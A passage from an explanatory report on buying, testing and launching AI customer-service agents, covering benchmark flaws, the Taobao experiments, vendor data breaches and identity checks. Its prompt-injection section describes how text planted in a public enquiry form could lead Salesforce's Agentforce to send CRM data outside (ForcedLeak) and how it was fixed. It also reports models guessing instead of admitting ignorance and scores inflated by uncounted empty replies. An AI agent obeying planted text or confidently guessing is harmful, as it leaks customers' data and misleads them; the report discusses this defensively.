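Yano and colleagues also found that τ-bench treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical faults, which it retried up to three times and then left out of the score. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended half of its airline conversations with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%, higher than any of the ten other models in the comparison. When they counted those conversations as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. The correction made little difference to the strongest models.

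Agents can also score well because they were given the answers in advance. In December 2025, the Princeton researchers removed one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline*, another of their leaderboards, because the agent's instructions included tasks from the test as examples. Newer models may also have been trained on the tasks, which Sierra published in 2024.

Simulated customers are a further weakness. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are more patient than real callers and have perfect memories, and that the tools in their test respond instantly. A real customer may read out the wrong order number or hang up during a pause, so a simulated test probably overstates how well an agent will do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers with people on 165 τ-bench tasks, kept the agent and the scoring the same, and found that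 people behaved differently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with people on 18 retail tasks and concluded that the simulated ones are unreliable stand-ins.

Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is when they depart from their scripts. In the Japanese retail test, GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 conversations. A language model that reviewed these failures attributed 36 to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. A company should therefore read a sample of failed conversations before deciding that its agent needs work.

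Sierra created τ-bench and sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in what the test covers and how the results look. This is less of a concern because Sierra publishes the tasks and code, which outsiders have used to find faults in the test. The more practical problem for a buyer is that most published scores are for a language model with standard instructions. The agents that Sierra, Fin or Decagon would supply have their own instructions and checks, so the underlying model's score doesn't show how well a vendor's agent works.

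### Consistency and confidence

A company needs more than accuracy from an agent. The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using four further measures borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that two years of new models had brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. The table gives the scores, where 1 is best, of the 13 agents on Princeton's leaderboard for the 26 sound airline tasks.

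| Measure | What it would mean for the kettle shop | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same claim gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | 0.62–0.82 |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right | 0.41–0.87 |
| Robustness | The agent copes when a tool times out or a customer words a request differently | 0.85–0.99 |
| Safety | The agent seldom breaks a rule, and does little harm when it does | 0.81–1.00 |

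Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Agents coped well with small disturbances but were much less consistent when they repeated a task. The researchers measure this consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The most accurate agent solved 83.1% of tasks and averaged 0.77, while the next most accurate solved 80.8% and averaged 0.65.

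Predictability matters because many companies want an agent to transfer a customer whenever it is unsure. The agent with 80.8% accuracy scored 0.81 on predictability. That score is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so the same agent would also have scored 0.81 if it had claimed to be certain every time. When the researchers compared its successes with its failures, its confidence was higher for the success in only 52% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The best of the 13 agents reached 75%. A shop that told its agent to escalate whenever its confidence fell below 80% would therefore miss many of the failures. Separate signals, like those Alibaba uses on Taobao, are a safer basis for escalation.

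Models also differ in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, another test from Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know a fact. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

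These percentages measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so a model with a lower percentage can still give more wrong answers overall. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong 5.9% of the time, while one that knows 40% and guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong 6.6% of the time. The test also covers general knowledge, while a customer service agent can look things up in the company's documents. The guessing rate matters most when the documents don't cover a question, such as whether the kettle's guarantee applies abroad.

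### Writing the company's own test

Public benchmarks can help a company rule out weak models, but their tasks are set in an invented shop with a short policy. The kettle shop can write its own tests in the same form, with a copy of its database, a script for each customer and the correct final records. In one script, a customer asks for a refund on the missing kettle, which costs more than the agent may refund, so the agent should transfer the customer to staff without issuing a refund.

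The tests need a mix of correct results, because an agent that does nothing will score well if the records should stay unchanged in too many tests. Some test customers should give a wrong postcode, change their minds halfway through or ask for something the policy forbids. Others should ask questions that the shop's documents don't answer, and the agent should pass only if it admits this or transfers the customer.

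OpenAI's *voice agent evaluation* recommends testing phone agents first on single requests in synthetic speech, then on replayed recordings, and finally in whole conversations with a simulated caller. Failures in the first stage are easy to trace because each test contains only one request. Recordings of real customers help most in the second stage, because they contain the accents, background noise and hesitations of the people who will call.

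The number of tests depends on how small an error rate the company wants to rule out. If an agent passes 150 independent tests without a failure, the company can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 2% of the time on contacts like those. The company would need about 300 tests without a failure for 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Refunds and changes to customers' accounts warrant more tests than delivery queries.

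## Launching with live customers and handing over to staff

Simulated customers are more patient than real ones, so an agent that passes every test can still do badly when people start writing to it. A company can limit the harm by letting the agent serve a few customers at first and watching closely what happens to them.

### Starting with a small share of customers

Nubank gives each new version of an agent 1% to 5% of the relevant conversations. Gupta and colleagues then watch the self-service rate, customer satisfaction, the error rate and how many conversations go to staff, and increase the new version's share in stages. They treat a change of language model like any other new version and repeat all their offline tests first.

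These measures mean little without a comparison group of customers who get the old service over the same days. If the kettle shop launches its agent in January and compares the results with December's, it will mostly measure the end of the Christmas rush. The shop should form the two groups at random and keep each customer in the same group for the whole trial, so that if a customer comes back two days later, it knows which service failed to solve the problem.

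The length of the trial depends on how small a change the company wants to notice. When the comparison group is much larger than the agent's group, a good approximation is:

n = 7.84 × s² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of results the company needs from the agent's group, s is the standard deviation of the measure, and d is the change to detect. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of d at the usual 5% significance level.

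The table applies the formula to a company with a million suitable contacts a year. It uses figures from Taobao, where 17% of customers rated their chats, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.77 on a five-point scale, and 43% of chats led to a repeat contact.

| Change to detect | Contacts the agent must handle | Time with 1% of contacts | Time with 5% of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating falls by 0.4 points | About 900 | 5 weeks | 1 week |
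| Repeat contacts rise from 43% to 45.3% | About 3,600 | 19 weeks | 4 weeks |

A company that expands an AI agent from 1% of its customers to all of them after two weeks without apparent problems has ruled out a disaster but few smaller problems.

Results from the first weeks can also be unrepresentative, and a manager who relies on them might remove a system too soon. *Voice-Based AI in Call Center Customer Service* describes a field experiment at a large telecommunications company that introduced an older kind of voice AI. At first, callers spent longer with the machine and asked for staff more often. These effects faded, but a drop in complaints lasted.

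Deciding in advance what counts as failure makes it harder for managers who have already paid for the agent to explain away a bad result. Alcobaça and colleagues set such criteria when they screen new versions in simulation, and they judge the old version by the same measures. The kettle shop could decide beforehand to stop its live trial if the agent issues a single refund above its limit, or if repeat contacts rise by more than two percentage points.

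### Why one measure misleads

Sending difficult customers to staff raises an AI agent's satisfaction score but lowers its self-service rate, so either figure can mislead on its own.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact the kettle shop's agent. The 800 with easy problems rate the service 4.5 out of 5, and the 200 with difficult problems rate it 2.5. The shop then tells the agent to transfer all the difficult cases.

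| | Agent keeps everyone | Agent transfers difficult cases, and staff answer quickly | Agent transfers difficult cases, and staff have a long queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from customers with difficult problems | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Rating of the agent's own conversations | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Self-service rate | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Average rating from all 1,000 customers | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

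The agent's own rating rises to 4.5 and the self-service rate falls to 80% whether the transfers help customers or leave them worse off. The shop can tell which has happened only if it surveys everyone who started with the agent, including the people it transferred, and reports one score for them all.

### Alibaba's experiment with an AI agent

The fullest published comparison of an AI agent with human workers comes from Taobao. Wang and colleagues analysed an experiment that Alibaba ran there from 15 to 31 August 2024. Their data cover 647 workers and 680,676 chats, including chats from the two weeks before the agent went live.

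Alibaba randomly assigned the workers to two groups. The 345 in the control group handled every chat themselves. The other 302 supervised the AI agent on chats that Alibaba had classed as suitable for it, and handled the rest as before. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the previous fortnight, to remove the effect of lasting differences between workers.

| Type of chat | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts within seven days | Customer rating, out of 5 |
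|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the AI agent | 5.8% | 16.8% shorter | No clear change | 0.412 lower |
| Left to people | 94.2% | 1.8% shorter | No clear change | 0.091 higher |
| All | 100% | 3.2% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |

The agent saved time without clearly solving fewer problems, but customers liked it less. The finding on repeat contacts is the least certain. In the main analysis, repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points on suitable chats, which could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so a company should allow for a small increase.

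The higher ratings on chats left to people are surprising because the agent took no part in those chats. Workers who supervised an agent switched away from these customers less often, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers gave them more attention. But the difference was only about six seconds a chat, compared with an average of 213 seconds that workers spent away from each chat, which seems too little to explain the whole gain.

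The gain also depends on the agent taking only a small share of chats. If both effects on ratings stayed the same as that share grew, the average rating would start to fall once the agent took more than about 18% of chats. Even below that point, some customers gain while others lose.

### Four ways a chat with the agent could go

Wang and colleagues grouped the agent's chats by whether and how a human worker became involved. In a technical transfer, the program that detects requests beyond the agent's abilities handed the chat to staff. The program that detects frustration triggered transfers of upset customers. The table compares each group with similar chats that control workers handled from the start.

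| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical transfer | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Transfer after the customer became upset | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points higher | 0.928 lower |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points lower, on weak evidence | 0.524 lower |
| No transfer | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | 0.858 lower |

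The paper's percentages here are differences on a logarithmic scale, which approximate ordinary percentage changes well only when the changes are small. In ordinary percentages, chats with no transfer were about 48% shorter, those with an upset customer were about 50% longer, and technical transfers were about 21% longer.

The upset customers gave the worst ratings, but they were few. When each group is weighted by its size, chats with no transfer account for about two-thirds of the agent's overall loss in ratings. Repeat contacts after those chats barely changed, so the agent seems to have solved the problems about as well as people did. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the way the agent communicated. A company that tracked only repeat contacts would have judged these chats successful.

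Based on the mix of issues in each group, the agent also completed without a transfer about 46% of the payment chats it received, but only about 8% of the after-sales chats. A single containment figure for "suitable" chats would have hidden that difference, and Alibaba could have raised its average just by removing after-sales chats from the agent's list.

The comparisons between the four groups are weaker evidence than the experiment as a whole. Wang and colleagues matched chats on the customer, the worker, the type of problem and the mood of the opening message, but they sorted the agent's chats by what happened later. Chats in which the customer became upset were probably more difficult from the start, in ways the opening message didn't reveal, so the 0.928 drop may exaggerate the harm the agent did. Chats with no transfer went smoothly and were probably easier to begin with, so the agent's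 real effect on that kind of customer could be worse than 0.858.

The case for stepping in early has the same problem, because supervisors chose which chats to take over and may have picked those they could still rescue.

### Why staff did less for upset customers

Workers who took over a chat with an upset customer sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about ten after a technical transfer or when they had stepped in unprompted. They also replied more slowly. Based on a language model's grading of their messages, they asked fewer useful questions, offered weaker solutions and took less initiative. They showed as much empathy as in other chats.

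Wang and colleagues explain this with learned helplessness, a psychological theory that people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will make a difference. Transfers for frustration came late in the conversation, after the customer had tried and failed several times to get help. By then the chat looked lost to the worker, who put less effort into it. Supervisors who stepped in unprompted usually did so earlier, while the customer was only mildly annoyed, and they put in about as much effort as after a technical transfer.

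This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The difference of about one message in ten is small, and an upset customer may simply leave sooner. Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba applied a quality bonus to the chats left to people, but paid for suitable chats by volume, whoever finished them, so a worker who won back an angry customer may have earned nothing extra. Pay can't be the whole reason, because workers tried harder after technical transfers on the same terms.

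### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

If early intervention helps, a company could employ some staff only to watch the agent's conversations. These specialists would probably notice trouble sooner and be readier to step in. But they would spend their days with customers the software had already annoyed, which is exhausting, and would gradually forget how to handle a contact from start to finish.

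Mixed roles, as at Taobao, preserve those skills and may have produced the better ratings on the chats that staff handled themselves. But a worker serving three customers herself may not notice that a fourth, who is talking to the agent, is losing patience.

Wang and colleagues recommend neither specialist supervisors nor mixed roles for every company. Every supervisor in the experiment had a mixed role, so the advantages of specialists are only inferred. A company with enough staff could test both arrangements by giving one team supervision shifts of a few hours and leaving another with mixed roles. The program that detects frustration reacted too late, so improving it would help under either arrangement.

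### How far the results still apply

Alibaba built its agent in May 2024, and models have since become much better at tasks like those in τ-bench. A current agent should therefore need far fewer technical transfers, which were the largest group on Taobao.

Better reasoning may improve ratings less, because the largest loss came from chats in which the agent apparently solved the problem. The company would therefore need to change how the agent talks. Newer models write more naturally, which should help, but the benchmarks don't measure whether customers like them.

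Nubank's live tests are more recent, but they compared new agents with older software, so they can't show whether a 2026 agent would still score 0.4 points lower than people answering the same questions.

### Giving the AI to staff instead

An agent-assist tool avoids the handover, because a person talks to the customer throughout. Alibaba had tested one on Taobao a few months before it tested the agent. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 workers with less than a year's experience. About half of them, chosen at random, got the tool in January and February 2024. The tool suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore.

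Workers with the tool identified the problem 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster. Their ratings rose by 0.042 points, and repeat contacts within three days did not change. These effects are small partly because workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18% of them never used one. Ni and colleagues also point out that the tool gave workers no new powers. For example, it could help them explain a refund decision but did not let them change it.

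The averages combine very different results for different workers. Ratings rose by 0.812 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest ratings before the experiment. They fell by 0.283 points among the fifth with the highest, where repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points.

The best workers spent more time away from each customer when they used the tool, and about half the time, they left to start diagnosing another customer's problem. They took longer to reply in the later stages of the chat, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues found little sign that the best workers had received worse suggestions or relied on them too heavily, and conclude that the tool disrupted a routine that had worked well.

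An earlier study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), found a similar pattern in longer, more technical conversations. It followed 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, who supported small American businesses that used a large company's software. The AI tool ran on GPT-3 and was trained on past chats, with extra weight on those by top performers.

Workers with access to the AI tool resolved 15% more problems an hour, and less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30% more. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Customer satisfaction didn't change on average, and the quality of the most skilled workers' conversations fell slightly. Customers asked for a manager less often, and fewer new workers quit.

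Managers chose when each worker got the tool, so the rollout was not randomised. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between workers, and a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations. AI-suggested replies made workers 22% faster and their messages more empathetic and informative. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive, but those complaining again about the same problem hardly did, because better-worded replies couldn't fix underlying faults such as repeated delivery failures.

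All three studies suggest giving these tools to new staff first and letting the best staff decline them. The gains vary more than the averages imply. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and work, puts productivity gains in field experiments at 15–30%, so Alibaba's 1.1% cut in chat length is unusually small. Alibaba's workers already had a library of approved replies, and their chats were short and standardised, which left the tool less to improve.

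For a company choosing between an AI assist tool and an AI agent, the Taobao experiments show a trade-off between ratings and staff time. The assist tool raised ratings slightly, but a worker still had to attend to every chat. The agent lowered ratings on its chats but completed about a third of them without anyone stepping in. The experiments covered different chats and workers, so their figures can't be compared more exactly.

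### How customers react to an AI

Customers' opinions of AI service are poor and may be getting worse. Customer Service Manager reports a survey of 6,000 people in the US, UK and Canada by AnswerConnect, a company that campaigns for "people, not bots". Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share who preferred a real person rose from 83% to 85%, and the share who would hang up on an AI rose from 29% to 31%. These two-point changes may be little more than noise. The large share who preferred a real person is more informative, though AnswerConnect had an interest in that result.

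A survey by the research firm Metrigy suggests that fewer people would hang up. Oriserve's *59% of Consumers Will Trust an AI Voice Agent* reports that 59.1% of the 1,000 North American consumers surveyed would give an AI voice agent time to help if they could reach a person afterwards. Another 30% would ask for a person immediately, and 11% would hang up. Oriserve, which sells voice agents, says callers are less patient when they can't reach a person, but these figures are not evidence for that because they don't include a group without that option.

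Waiting on hold may annoy customers as much as dealing with software does. CX Foundation (2026) cites a vendor's survey in which 75% of consumers said they hang up after too long on hold, up 25 percentage points from a year earlier. Customers who say they prefer a person may still choose an AI agent over a 20-minute queue.

*Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, which predates modern language models, is the best-known field experiment on how customers react when a chatbot identifies itself. More than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't reveal what it was, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

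The effect was much smaller when the call concerned work. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran an experiment with 11,000 drivers on a Chinese freight platform, who had a reason to listen to any caller offering a load. Telling them that the caller was a chatbot reduced their response rate by about 11%.

In both experiments the company called the customer. A customer who calls about a missing kettle wants something from the shop and is less likely to hang up when she hears the word "AI", so neither result predicts how she'd react. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) may provide more direct evidence on language-model agents. It registers an experiment in which an AI agent calls 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI is calling, for example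 that it can offer an earlier appointment. The registry doesn't list any results yet.

A company can tell customers in one sentence at the start that they are talking to an AI and how to reach a person. If it conceals the AI, a customer who finds out halfway through a complaint is likely to trust the company less afterwards, which matters to a business that has to keep customers for years. Concealment might still look profitable, since many people can't tell. Inquirer's *When AI feels real* reports research by Twilio, a communications software company, in which 90% of consumers failed to identify AI voice clips correctly. Guessing would get about half of such clips right, so the 90% probably includes anyone who made even one mistake.

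### Designing the handover

Nubank's agents transfer a customer when the situation falls outside their routines, they can't retrieve the data they need, or they have low confidence in their answer. The first two triggers are more reliable, because code can check whether a look-up failed, whereas agents are often confident in wrong answers. The kettle shop should also transfer any customer who asks for a person, because customers who have to argue for a transfer will be upset by the time they reach staff, and staff find upset customers the hardest to help.

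The trigger for transferring frustrated customers to staff needs to be sensitive, because on Taobao the program acted after the damage was done. The shop could transfer customers who have repeated the same request twice, without waiting for angry words. This would send some patient people to staff unnecessarily. To measure that drawback, the shop can try a strict and a loose setting on two random groups during the staged launch, then compare the ratings and repeat contacts of everyone in each group.

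The worker who takes over should receive the whole conversation, the agent's tool results and the reason for the transfer. If the agent has already confirmed the customer's address and checked the parcel's tracking, the worker can then start with the refund. Without this information, the customer has to explain the problem again.

The first human reply also has to sound human. Zhang and Narayandas found that after a chatbot failed, customers who received a very quick reply suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slowing the replies improved their mood. Giving the worker's name and mentioning something specific, such as the address the courier recorded, may work better than an artificial delay, but the experiment didn't test that.

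Transfers only work if someone is free to answer, so the company must plan its staffing around them. A trial with 5% of contacts shows how many the agent transfers each hour, and the company can multiply those numbers by 20 to estimate transfers after the full launch. It also needs enough people, or an outsourcer on call, to handle every contact when the agent stops working. At night, when no staff are available, the agent should say so, offer to arrange a call at a stated time the next morning, and pass its notes to the person who will call.

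## Protecting customer data and accounts

An AI agent that issues refunds or sends out new cards has to read and change customer records. When a vendor runs the agent, the company gives that access to another firm's software. Outsourcers' staff have had similar access for decades, but each normally logs in under their own name and opens records one at a time. A vendor's agent usually connects through one account that serves thousands of conversations at once, so a thief who takes over that account may be able to reach every customer's records.

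Permission to change records adds to the danger. A thief who can edit the kettle customer's record, as well as read her home address in it, can replace her email address, reset her password and order goods at her expense.

### Where the customer's data goes

The agent handles identity data, such as names, addresses and dates of birth, and produces a recording or transcript of every conversation. The vendor also stores access keys, which are strings of characters that let one program use another without a person logging in. Anyone who has a stolen key can use it, usually without the password or phone code a worker would need.

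One call about the missing kettle could pass through four outside companies, although a single company may do several of these jobs.

| Company | What it receives | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-software company | The caller's voice | Copy the voice |
| AI vendor | Recording, transcript, identity details and keys to the shop's systems | Impersonate the caller, and use the keys to reach other customers' records |
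| Model developer | The transcript and the result of each look-up | Read that conversation |
| Hosting company | Whatever the vendor stores | The same as at the vendor, unless the vendor has encrypted the data |

The contact-centre platform Genesys is an example of such a chain. Genesys says its AI agents can work across clients' billing systems and their customer relationship management (CRM) systems, which hold customers' details and past cases. The agents use a model from another company, Scaled Cognition, and Genesys runs its cloud service in Amazon's data centres. The conversations may never reach Scaled Cognition if the model runs inside Genesys's own systems, so a buyer has to ask where it runs.

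The chain can also grow after the buyer has checked it. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the sales-software company added three subprocessors, outside firms that handle clients' data on its behalf, between February and May 2026, including the AI vendor Ada. All three cover Drift, Salesloft's chat product for company websites, so a client that approved the list in January had an outdated one by June.

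### The theft of Drift's access keys

The best-documented breach of this kind came through Drift. Between March and June 2025, an intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, and copied some of the code stored there. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the keys that connected Drift to its clients' other software. From 8 to 18 August, they used those keys to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's warning about the campaign, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) say it did not involve a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Larsen said over 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

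The thieves mainly wanted passwords and keys to other systems, and searched the stolen data for them. Support cases are a good place to look because customers with technical problems often paste in sensitive information they shouldn't share.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift's chatbot on its website, published the fullest account by a victim. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days studying how the company organised support cases. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of the cases, but not the attachments, in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. The cases included customers' contact details and whatever they had written to support staff. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access keys in the text and replaced them all, though it had seen no sign of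 misuse. The company apologised and said it was responsible for its choice of tools.

Cloudflare's customers depended on how quickly Salesloft and Salesforce reported the breach. They cancelled the stolen keys on 20 August but did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August, six days after the theft. Salesloft's first public notice asked clients to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but Krebs on Security (2025) points out that it did not suggest any keys had been stolen. On 28 August, Google advised every Drift client to treat all keys connected to the product as potentially compromised, including those for services other than Salesforce. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September.

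In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why the company kept the keys in its cloud systems. In its summary of the finished investigation, Salesloft said the intruder used GitHub access tokens, but it did not say how the intruder obtained them.

Some clients lost less than others. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* collects company statements, including one from HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers to find security flaws. HackerOne said the intruder saw some of its Salesforce records but none of its customers' vulnerability reports, because it stored those separately.

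The weakness was the vendor's store of keys, so nobody had to trick Drift's chatbot. Any program connected to a company's customer records creates a similar risk. The risk is greater with an AI agent because its keys may also let it issue refunds and change accounts.

### Breaches at vendors and outsourcers in 2026

The Drift theft may have led to a breach at Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcer that provides call centres and AI chatbots. The company confirmed in 2026 that hackers had broken in, and a group called ShinyHunters claimed to have taken one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. Cybersecurity Dive reports that samples the group gave Reuters included call-centre recordings and personal data from at least two dozen of Telus Digital's business customers. If the petabyte figure is right, recordings probably make up much of it, because written records take up far less space.

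ShinyHunters said it got into Telus Digital with Google Cloud credentials that it had found in the data stolen through Salesloft. This is unconfirmed, as Telus Digital has not disclosed how the hackers entered, but it is plausible because the Drift thieves were looking for this kind of credential. CPO Magazine points out that stolen support tickets can also help criminals deceive people. A caller who knows what the kettle customer complained about, and when, can easily pass for someone from the shop.

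Genesys discovered a breach on 16 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Genesys contains security breach*. The intruder entered the company's CRM and staff-training systems and stole data. Arghire (2026) reports in *Genesys Hack Exposes Customer Data From Internal Systems* that the platforms that run clients' contact centres were not affected. That separation matters to callers, but a vendor's CRM can still hold details of its clients' staff that would help a criminal impersonate the vendor.

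Companies that check identities for others are also targets. In September 2026, the South African investment platforms EasyEquities and Satrix warned customers about a possible leak through an outside verification provider, as Moyo (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber breaches rock SA firms*. Both said their own platforms were secure. Verification providers may hold copies of customers' identity documents, which are harder to change than a password.

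### Breaches through human staff

The largest of these breaches, by number of people, began with a call to a human worker. In February 2026, the Dutch phone company Odido confirmed that hackers had taken data on 6.2 million accounts from a customer contact system. *Odido confirms massive breach; 6.2 Million customers impacted* (Paganini, 2026) lists names, addresses, dates of birth, bank details and identity document numbers among the stolen data. Odido said the hackers did not get passwords, call logs or billing information.

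Whittaker (2026) reports in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* that the Dutch authorities have confirmed the hacker phoned a customer support worker and captured the worker's credentials with a fake login page. After Odido refused to pay, the hackers published the data, including customer service notes. Have I Been Pwned's *Odido Data Breach* matched the data to six million email addresses.

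Similar calls have led to data breaches at other companies. In August 2026, a ShinyHunters member talked an employee of RingCentral, a business phone company, into revealing a password, which exposed 1.6 million records (PCWPlus.hu, *Egy telefonos cég 1,6 millió ügyfél adatait adta szivárogtatók kezére*). A similar call to Cisco exposed basic profile data on registered users of its website, but no passwords. Whittaker writes that the top phone scammers of this kind don't use AI.

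Workers can also sell access. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy customer data. It counted 69,461 affected customers and expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million. Reuters later reported that at least one of the workers was employed by the outsourcer TaskUs in India.

| Breach | Way in | Known scale |
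|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Keys stolen from a chat vendor | Over 700 organisations potentially affected |
| Telus Digital, 2026 | Undisclosed; hackers say they used credentials from the Drift theft | Data from at least two dozen business customers in samples |
| Odido, February 2026 | Phone call to a support worker | 6.2 million accounts |
| RingCentral, August 2026 | Phone call to an employee | 1.6 million records |
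| Coinbase, disclosed May 2025 | Bribed support workers | 69,461 customers |

The table shows that human staff are a weak standard for judging AI agents, and an agent won't take a bribe or type its password into a fake page. The table can't show whether agents are safer than people, because one row counts organisations and another counts customers, and because people still answer most contacts and so have had more chances to fail.

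However, replacing some of the staff removes less risk than it seems to. Suppose each worker has a 0.1% chance of falling for such a call in a year, and any one worker's login can open the whole database. With 1,000 workers, the chance that at least one is fooled is about 63%. With 400 workers it is still about 33%, and the company has added the risk of a breach at its AI vendor. Limiting what each login can open would help far more than cutting the number of logins.

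### Prompt injection

AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, a form of deception specific to them, in which someone plants text where the agent will read it to make it follow an outsider's wishes instead of the company's. The attack can work because a language model receives the company's instructions, the customer's messages and the contents of documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts it should obey.

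A customer who tells the agent that the manager has approved a $500 refund is trying something similar, but a limit in the code stops that. Planted text is more serious because it can harm someone else. An agent may read emails, delivery notes, product reviews and attachments, all of which an outsider can write. The agent may not read the planted text until it is working for another customer or a member of staff.

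In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed a flaw of this kind, called ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce. An outsider could submit text through a public enquiry form that would influence an agent when an employee later asked it about the enquiry. The agent might then have sent data from the client's CRM, such as customers' contact details and records of past dealings, to an outside address. Noma rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. It found the flaw through its own research, not by investigating an attack.

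Noma had told Salesforce about the flaw in July. Salesforce's main fix, on 8 September, was to let agents send data only to web addresses on an approved list. It also took back control of an expired address that its security rules still trusted. The main fix is more dependable because it does not rely on the model recognising hostile text, but the list must be kept up to date, as the expired address shows.

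The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that an agent can leak data this way when it combines access to private data, exposure to outsiders' text and a means of sending information out. A customer service agent has to read outsiders' text, because customers are outsiders, but the company can restrict the other two. If the kettle shop's agent can open only the verified customer's record and send messages only to the contact details already on it, an attacker who plants text can steal much less data and has nowhere useful to send it.

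This doesn't prevent a deceived agent from giving the customer false information or cancelling her order. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, so a company should plan for an agent that sometimes obeys the wrong person.

### Knowing who is calling

Thefts like Odido's also make security questions less reliable, because a date of birth, an address or an account number proves little about a caller once criminals have published it. Voice checks have become unreliable too. In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his voice to get past the voice check on his Lloyds Bank account, and voice cloning has improved since.

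| Check | Main weakness | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth, postcode or account number | Criminals may have it from an earlier breach | Finding the record |
| The phone number the call comes from | A caller can disguise it | Finding the record |
| Voice match | AI can copy a voice | A minor extra signal |
| Code sent by text message | A fraudster may take over the number or persuade the customer to read out the code | Delivery queries and small refunds |
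| Approval in the company's app, after the customer has logged in | The customer may approve without reading | Payments and changes to the account |

The strength of the identity check should depend on the request. After a light check, the kettle shop can tell a caller that a parcel is late, but it should ask for approval in the app before changing an email address. It should also notify the old address and wait a day before allowing expensive orders. This delays some honest customers, and people who don't use the app will need another route, such as a call back to the number on file.

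One advantage of an AI agent is that software can keep a customer's record locked until the identity check succeeds, whereas a human worker may give in to a caller who is crying or in a hurry. But the company must protect calls transferred to its staff equally well, or a fraudster who fails the agent's check will ask for a person.

A customer's AI assistant may also write to the shop or phone it on her behalf. Sandle (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that more than half of consumers now use AI to help with customer service queries, though much of that is probably asking a chatbot for advice. The shop needs to know whether the customer authorised the assistant, much as it would if a relative phoned for her.

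The customer could log in to her account and give her assistant a limited permission, for example to make a claim on this order within the next seven days. The assistant would then get its own key, which can't change her address, and the shop could cancel that key without resetting her password. On the phone, the shop's agent could send a request to the customer's app and wait for her approval.

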